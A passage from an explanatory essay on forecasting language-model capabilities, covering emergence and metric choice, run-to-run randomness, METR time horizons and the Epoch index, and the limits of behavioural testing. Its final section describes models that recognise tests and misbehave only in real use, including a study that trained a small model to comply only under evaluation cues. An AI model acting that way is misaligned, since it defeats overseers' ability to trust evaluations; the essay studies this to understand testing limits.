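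Each comparison used the same models and scores, and changed only the horizontal axis. C4 is filtered English web text, so a model trained on it probably has to be quite good overall before it reaches a given loss on code. Comparing models at equal loss on code then favours models trained on C4.

Results can also differ between studies that look very similar. Ten tasks appeared both in the data from Gadre and colleagues and in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues put the models from both on the same validation text, and three tasks had clearly different trends:

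- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study and followed a clean curve in the second. The first study used fewer answer choices per question.
- BoolQ improved with lower loss in the first study and had no visible trend in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

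The studies also used different prompts, architectures and numbers of worked examples. Lourie and colleagues left another of the ten tasks, Social IQa, out of their analysis because the first study's software had the wrong answers marked as correct. A trend that a forecaster takes from someone else's study depends on all such details.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that both studies could share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable. Krajewski and colleagues, however, found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The share of tasks that count as predictable depends on which tasks and training runs are included, so the 39% would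 be a poor estimate for a different set of benchmarks.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

Researchers already disagreed about breakthrough tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that one can't predict such abilities simply by extrapolating smaller models' performance.

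Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, which has probability p¹⁰:

| Probability of each correct token, p | Loss per token, nats | Average number of correct tokens | Probability that the whole answer is correct |
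|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The number of correct tokens rises steadily from the first row, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions and p = 0.5, the model has an 82% chance of getting none right. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found that as models grew, they got more and more of the digits right in addition problems.

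If this is the whole explanation, a forecaster can extrapolate p and raise it to the tenth power. The forecast of p has to be very accurate, however, because raising it to the tenth power magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects p to be 0.95 and it turns out to be 0.93, the predicted exact-match score is 60% and the real one is 48%. The jump still matters to anyone using the model, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument about metrics is therefore mainly about whether people can anticipate an ability, and much less about how suddenly it becomes useful.

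The format of a test can have a similar effect, so that the same questions give either a gradual curve or an abrupt one. Bhagia and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by checking which answer text the model gave the highest probability, and this measured progress well even in small models. The more familiar format lists the choices and asks for a letter. They report that models show no ability in this format until they have several billion parameters.

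Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.08, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 0.20 and 0.25. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer and others, concludes that scores are much harder to predict than loss partly because each step in calculating accuracy from the model's probabilities weakens the relationship with scale.

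Bhagia and colleagues tried including the wrong answers in the loss. This helped on some tasks, but on MMLU it raised the prediction error for their larger target from 0.7% to 20.2%.

### Jumps that smoother metrics don't remove

Some jumps in benchmark scores remain even with a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, models did better than chance only once their loss fell below a threshold, with both continuous and discontinuous metrics. They concluded that extrapolating the trend among models with loss above the threshold can't predict scores below it.

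Once someone has found such a threshold, forecasters can use a scaling law for loss to estimate roughly how much compute a model needs to cross it. A small error in the threshold can change this estimate a lot. On the earlier invented loss curve, 1 + 2C^(−0.10), reaching a loss of 1.45 takes about three times as much compute as reaching 1.50. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, forecasters don't know where it is or whether there is one.

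Some thresholds come from limits on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Changing the metric wouldn't let a network with too few layers solve it, so the problem is a good counterexample to the claim that all emergence comes from metrics. It is weaker evidence about the abilities people usually argue over, such as arithmetic and answering exam questions, because nobody has shown that these abilities require a minimum depth in the same way.

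### Runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that this can make a gradual change look sudden. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training at each model size with hundreds of random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the data.

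At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the metric alone did not create the jump.

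Suppose, for example, that a run succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 at five increasing sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each size. The plot has a 57% chance of showing a single jump from failure to success, at a size that depends partly on luck, and a 41% chance of showing a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded. The researcher couldn't tell from either plot that the probability of success rose in equal steps.

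The addition experiments also had a real threshold, but at a smaller network size than the apparent breakthrough. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, fewer than two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens.) Successful runs appeared abruptly at those sizes, but most runs still failed, so someone with a single run would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

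Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored that high with only 10% MMLU questions.

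Since random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, success here mostly meant learning to answer in the required format. Resetting part of a small model is also quite different from training a large one from scratch. The experiment shows that chance can split otherwise identical runs of a real language model into two groups, but it doesn't show how often this happens with the abilities of the largest models.

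*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines how abilities emerge during training, using ten runs of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier tokens it had to attend to for the task.

If researchers know what a network must learn before it gains an ability, they may be able to predict when that ability will appear in a particular run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Before a transformer can do this, one of its attention heads must learn to look at the previous token. Across 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, this head formed in almost the same order as induction appeared (a rank correlation of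 0.977). This typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of training. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the actual time induction appeared in all 15 runs held out for testing.

The researchers then tried to make their method fail. They built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and prevented ten networks from acquiring the full ability. The simple warning signal gave a false alarm in all ten, while a rule that combined it with other signs of the mechanism gave none. The researchers limit their claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors are already known. Their method improves on the grokking experiments, where Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know what to look for, but it still requires someone to have studied the ability in an earlier network.

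### Scores that fall and recover

On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. On others, performance gets worse at first and then improves again as models grow, which is called U-shaped scaling. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on each, the first by McKenzie and colleagues and the second by Jason Wei and others. The two patterns look the same unless the data include a model large enough to show the improvement.

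A U could arise on yes-or-no questions that contain the word "not". A small model might answer at random and score 50%. A medium-sized model that has learned which statements are usually true but ignores the "not" might score 20%, and a large model that interprets the whole sentence correctly might score 90%. A forecaster who had only the first two scores would expect the large model to score lower still, even though the medium-sized model had learned something the large one needs.

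Random variation between runs can produce the same shape. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which average accuracy fell as the networks grew, although the successful runs kept getting better. For example, suppose the share of successful runs falls from 60% to 40% while their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and failed runs score zero. The average then drops from 48% to 36%. Repeating the runs at each size would distinguish this from a task on which all models get worse.

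### When equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method assumes that models with the same loss get about the same benchmark score. Du and colleagues found that this holds for transformers of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, as long as the training corpus, tokenizer, and architecture stay the same.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, worked out which of these conditions matter most. They used over 6,000 saved copies of models from various training runs and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two followed a power law with a floor on each side:

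L_test ≈ E_test + K · (L_text − E_text)^κ

E_test and E_text are the lowest losses the model could reach on the benchmark and on general text, and K and κ come from the fit. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser had a minor effect, while model size, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and optimiser settings had little or none.

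More surprisingly, the architecture hardly mattered either. Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that processes text very differently, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same text. Developers can therefore probably change the architecture between their pilot runs and the large run without refitting the curve. But if they improve the training data, as they often do, the old curve may no longer apply.

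This result is weaker than it first appears because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the benchmark, not accuracy. Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance, yet the power law described its loss there as well as anywhere else. A forecaster could have predicted that loss very accurately and learned nothing about when Mamba's accuracy would rise above chance.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call the general pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They add that it can hold even for abilities nobody can predict in advance. If two models have the same loss and one has a known score, the forecaster can expect a similar score from the other. If the loss is lower than any model has reached, the forecaster has no model to compare with and must assume the shape of the curve, as with a scaling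 law.

Models with nearly identical losses can still differ substantially on downstream tasks, as in work by Liu and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The random successes and failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest one way this can happen, because a rare ability has little effect on the loss averaged over all text. If an ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats, it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 nats. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that further training can also shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, as when instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests.

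### Forecasting without a fixed formula

Hu and colleagues trained a forecasting network, NeuNeu, on real training runs, so they didn't have to choose a formula such as an exponential or a sigmoid. NeuNeu's average error was 44% lower than the sigmoid's. On MMLU, its average error was 2.0 points, while the sigmoid's was 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average score in the training data.

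Hu and colleagues also tested versions of NeuNeu with less information to find out where the improvement came from. The network kept about 90% of the improvement when it received only the run's earlier scores and no losses. Token probabilities supplied the other 10%, while the average loss added nothing useful to the earlier scores. In these experiments, a model's past scores predicted its future scores better than its loss did.

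The gap was widest on unfamiliar models, which included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid, which combines attention with a recurrent network. On these, the errors of the sigmoid and the formula with breaks were both about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu remained more accurate than both. It also did slightly better on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had withheld from its training than on the others, so it had not just memorised how each benchmark usually behaves.

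A developer deciding which of two training runs to continue needs their ranking more than their exact scores. NeuNeu picked the run that would finish ahead in 76.6% of pairs, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid and 50% by chance.

NeuNeu has only been tested on tasks where the model chooses among given answers, and Hu and colleagues expect that tasks where it writes its own may behave differently. Because NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a run, a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a large run, but needs the two-step method or a similar one to decide whether to start one.

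## Extending benchmark trends across successive models

To forecast several years ahead, forecasters usually plot the scores of released models against their release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it. They don't use pilot runs or training loss. The horizontal axis is time, and nobody controls what changes along it, so the line differs from a scaling law even though the plots look similar.

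### What changes along a calendar axis

The slope of such a trend combines growth in spending with improvements in algorithms, data and tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms have the effect of a further threefold increase, and together they make some measure of ability double every 131 days. If spending then stops growing while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time becomes 131 · log 12 / log 3, or about 296 days. If compute had instead grown threefold and algorithms had contributed the fourfold increase, it would become about 235 days. The scores before the slowdown would be identical in both cases, so a forecaster couldn't use them to determine which slowdown to expect.

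Something like this may explain the faster progress since 2024. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Anyone who extends the recent slope assumes that it won't fall back at that point, or that another source of improvement will take over.

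Most trend lines use only models that were the best available on release, so the scores they plot can never fall, even if the typical model gets worse.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend of this kind tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure that METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

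To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that for 29% of the 228 current tasks METR has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate.

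The AI then tries each task six times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. In an invented example with β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours, the model succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% one, which is roughly the ratio METR found in 2025.

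The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The horizon doesn't show that success varies widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

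The logistic curve isn't based on a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and an exponential decay curve to results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Exponential decay is what we would see if a model had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, with task length measured by the time a human needs. Both curves gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. But under exponential decay the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, so METR's ratio of about five doesn't quite fit a constant risk of failure.

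### How the window changes the doubling time

METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A slope of 0.005 doublings a day, for example, means a doubling time of 200 days.

In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. This agreement did not last. The table that METR (2026) published in January gives three different doubling times, depending on where the window starts. The last two columns extend each of them from the 320 minutes that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the developer Anthropic released in November 2025:

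| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the two-year forecasts range from under two weeks of work to about 40 weeks. Even for the window since 2023 alone, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the two-year forecast between about 120 and 600 hours. METR gives no interval for the period since 2024, which contains the fewest models.

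The windows give different results mainly because of a flat stretch in the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. A window that opens in 2024 starts near the end of this stretch, just before horizons began to climb.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, the range where the climb began, and follows close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth during 2024 may reflect the tasks more than the models. This can't explain all the growth, because the horizon also rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 in nine months,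 entirely above the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. For the January table, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

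### The correction and the ceiling

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 14.5 hours to about 12. The January table predates the correction. The slope barely changes, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and at the fastest rate horizons double about eight times in two years.

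The limits of the task suite are a more serious problem. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. Suppose a model passes 12 out of 20 tasks that each take 16 hours. With β = 0.6, a curve through that pass rate gives a horizon of 26 hours, and two more passes would raise it to 43 hours.

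METR's suite is becoming saturated, meaning that the best models pass too much of it for their scores to separate them. Saturation can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If a model's log-odds of passing a task rise by one each year, a pass rate of 50% becomes 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though the rate of improvement is constant. Another year would add about one point, or two tasks in a suite of 200, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

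On 20 November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An average over both kinds of task would depend on how many of each METR included, so the choice of tasks affects the trend even more in the new suite.

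### The Epoch index

One way round saturation is to combine many benchmarks and keep adding harder ones. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model m gets an ability A, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a steepness s, and Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores through a formula of the form

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b · (A_m − D_b)))

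Two models evaluated on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were evaluated on both, but the units of the resulting scores mean nothing by themselves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch, unlike METR, does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human time.

The index has risen more evenly than METR's horizons. Epoch puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, equates about five points with one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. By that conversion, the horizon doubles every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4. The first figure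 is almost exactly METR's doubling time since 2023. The match isn't independent confirmation, since the conversion comes from the same models.

Even a steadier trend plots scores against time, which leaves the cause of any acceleration open to dispute, as it is for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and found that scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

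Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule out that reading, but most forecasters have access only to the public ones.

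### Exponential or S-shaped

Whether AI progress looks exponential or levels off in a sigmoid, or logistic, curve depends partly on the measure plotted on the vertical axis. For much the same models, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially in minutes of human work, Epoch's index has risen roughly in a straight line, and the pass rate on any fixed test flattens near 100%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so none can establish that capability itself is growing exponentially or stalling.

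That still leaves the question of what the minutes will do next. METR fits an exponential to them because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because fitting a sigmoid to its early part gives wildly different ceilings for small differences in the data. The algebra bears this out. If E is the exponential forecast and K the ceiling, the logistic curve is

H = E / (1 + E/K)

At a horizon of 5.3 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours lowers H by 5% and a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers it by 0.5%. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve, which is too wide to reveal either effect. Two years later, at the 131-day rate, H would be 255 hours on the exponential, 203 hours with the 1,000-hour ceiling and 72 hours with the 100-hour ceiling. METR's reasoning is therefore a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

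According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast a slowdown, but the forecast was badly wrong about the next model released. METR's later time-horizon estimates didn't fit the forecast either. They were about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview.

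These results are evidence against a plateau in early 2026, but weaker evidence for any particular exponential. Opus 4.6 exceeded even the trend with an 89-day doubling time, which would have put it at only 9.4 hours. With intervals this wide, one model above a trend line is little evidence of the line's slope.

### How far to extend a trend

Alexander's essay is a reply to the slogan that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". He accepts the slogan but objects that we can't tell from it when a plateau will come, and that the plateau need not come just when someone analyses the data. The United Nations has repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. He chose these cases because the plateau failed to arrive, so they don't show how often that happens. His essay also includes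 a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and has stayed at around 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit.

For someone with no understanding of what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer probably hasn't arrived at a special moment. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's lifetime, then

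P(at least x more years | a years so far) = a / (a + x)

For a trend that began in 2019 and has run for seven years, the chance of ending within the next two is 2/9, the 22% that Alexander gives. The chance of at least seven more years is one half. (Seven is the median. The average under this formula is infinite.)

The starting date again makes a large difference. Alexander says that a trend's age should be counted from the last time the trend changed. If progress sped up in 2024, as METR's doubling times suggest, the current trend was only about two years old in early 2026, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 50%. A forecaster who takes the 89-day doubling time from the short window can't also take the seven-year lifespan from the long one.

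Under the uniform prior of the no-free-lunch theorems, a trend's past length gives no information about its future. Lindy's law replaces that prior with an assumption about how long trends last and when people look at them. Other assumptions are just as coherent. If trends break at random, once every three years on average, a trend has a 51% chance of surviving another two years whether it is one year old or fifty. The simplicity prior discussed earlier gives an even chance that a curve never breaks. Under that prior, a curve with a million regular observations has about a one in 200 chance of breaking before it is ten times as long, compared with 90% under Lindy's law. Lindy's law also assumes that people look at trends at random moments, which may be wrong because a graph attracts analysis when it is steep.

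Alexander is right that anyone who predicts that a trend will bend needs a reason for the date they give. But he also puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts that the trend will reach some worrying level, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't support that. He prefers to forecast by understanding the underlying process, such as how fast companies can build data centres. This approach is better where it is possible, because it forecasts the quantities that are changing over time.

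Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so nobody would have forecast these abilities by extending the trends in the table.

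Erdil starts from the human brain instead. He supposes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take a total amount of compute between what researchers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, his upper limit for evolution. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 orders of magnitude. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends mostly on his choice to spread the probability over orders of magnitude. If he had spread it evenly over FLOP, the chance of success would be about one in a trillion. Orders of magnitude seem much more sensible here, but that is a judgement about the problem and can't be derived from a trend.

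### Horizons measured at work

Naam mainly objects that extrapolated horizons are far longer than what companies see in their own work. In November 2026 he calculated that AI models reach 80% success only on research tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting Epoch's index into METR horizons gives between six and nine hours, 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

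Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or recent hire, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If a company estimates task lengths for its own experts, a nine-hour METR task could count as less than one hour. The remaining gaps would be three- to fourfold, which is still substantial but only about two doublings. According to METR's tracker, its tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

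OpenAI's *Research acceleration* makes it possible to check part of Naam's case. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

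| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, but the match is partly luck because he first adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The figure still supports his claim about the level. His figure for Google comes from data released with the Gemini Argon model. Those data cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

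His claim about growth is less secure. The 80% horizon hardly moved in seven months, which agrees with him. But neither success rate in OpenAI's data is close to 80%, and rounding the percentages could shift each of the two 80% horizon estimates by about four minutes. The 50% horizon, which requires much less extrapolation, doubled about every five months, slower than METR's trend since 2023 but faster than its trend since 2019.

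If real work stays a constant 33 times behind the benchmark, it is about five doublings late, which is less than two years at the 131-day rate. Extending METR's line then gives the right slope but a date that is too early by that amount. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark's slope doesn't apply to real work.

Other evidence supports Naam on the level but doesn't help with the slope. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Success also varies so much between kinds of work that a single horizon may not describe any of them. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

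OpenAI's trend also doesn't control for task selection. The company warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The success rates would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same estimated length, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid requests that fail.

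## Predicting behaviour outside the tests

OpenAI's warning about task selection also applies to tests of behaviour, because results on one set of tasks predict results on another only if the two sets are alike. Developers test whether a model will lie, help someone make a weapon or go beyond its instructions, and use the results to predict what it will do for customers. They can run thousands of tests, but a popular model may receive billions of requests.

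### When tests and uses come from the same source

In the most favourable case, the developer draws n test requests independently from the same distribution as future uses, and the model handles them all well. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With any higher failure rate, the developer would see a clean run less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To get it down to one failure in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

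The bound requires no prior over systems. A system could behave well on the 10,000 requests in the test and badly on all others, but a random draw has almost no chance of picking exactly those requests. A large random sample is likely to miss failures only if they are rare.

The trials must be independent. If a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 results give detailed information about those prompts but include only 100 draws from the population of prompts. If the model always fails on certain prompts and never on others, the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

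### How real use differs from the tests

Real use rarely comes from the same distribution as the tests. If one use in a thousand is of a kind that the tests never include, the test results put no limit on how often those uses fail. All of them could fail, which would add a million failures per billion uses.

Attackers also don't choose their requests to a model at random. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) compares the problem to software testing, where even simple programs have too many possible paths to check. A program with 50 yes-or-no branches in a row has about 10¹⁵ paths. Random tests can still show that ordinary users will seldom hit a faulty path, but an attacker can search for one automatically and reuse it.

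Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If the upper bound on the failure rate for a single step is 0.03%, up to 3% of 100-step tasks could include a failure, even if later steps are no riskier than the first. Further training produces a different model, which the earlier test results don't cover.

Models may also distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that they have become more likely to do so. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves with probability r when it classifies a situation as real use, and never otherwise. If it misclassifies one test in ten as real use, it fails each test with probability r/10. The 10,000 clean trials then put an upper bound of 0.3% on r, or three million failures in a billion uses. If it classifies every test correctly, the trials give no bound on r.

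Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this last case. One hypothesis might be that a model is honest everywhere, and another that it is honest only when it detects signs of a test. If each possible set of test results is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, no analysis of the results can tell the hypotheses apart. Good results then show only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave well under those tests.

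Santos-Grueiro showed that such models can exist by applying ordinary supervised training to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The resulting model complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied evaluation. This existence proof requires no prior, but it gives no information about how common such models are.

### Forecasting rare failures

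Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test can miss rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from tests in which they had not occurred. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Small elicitation probabilities add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

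Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−c)

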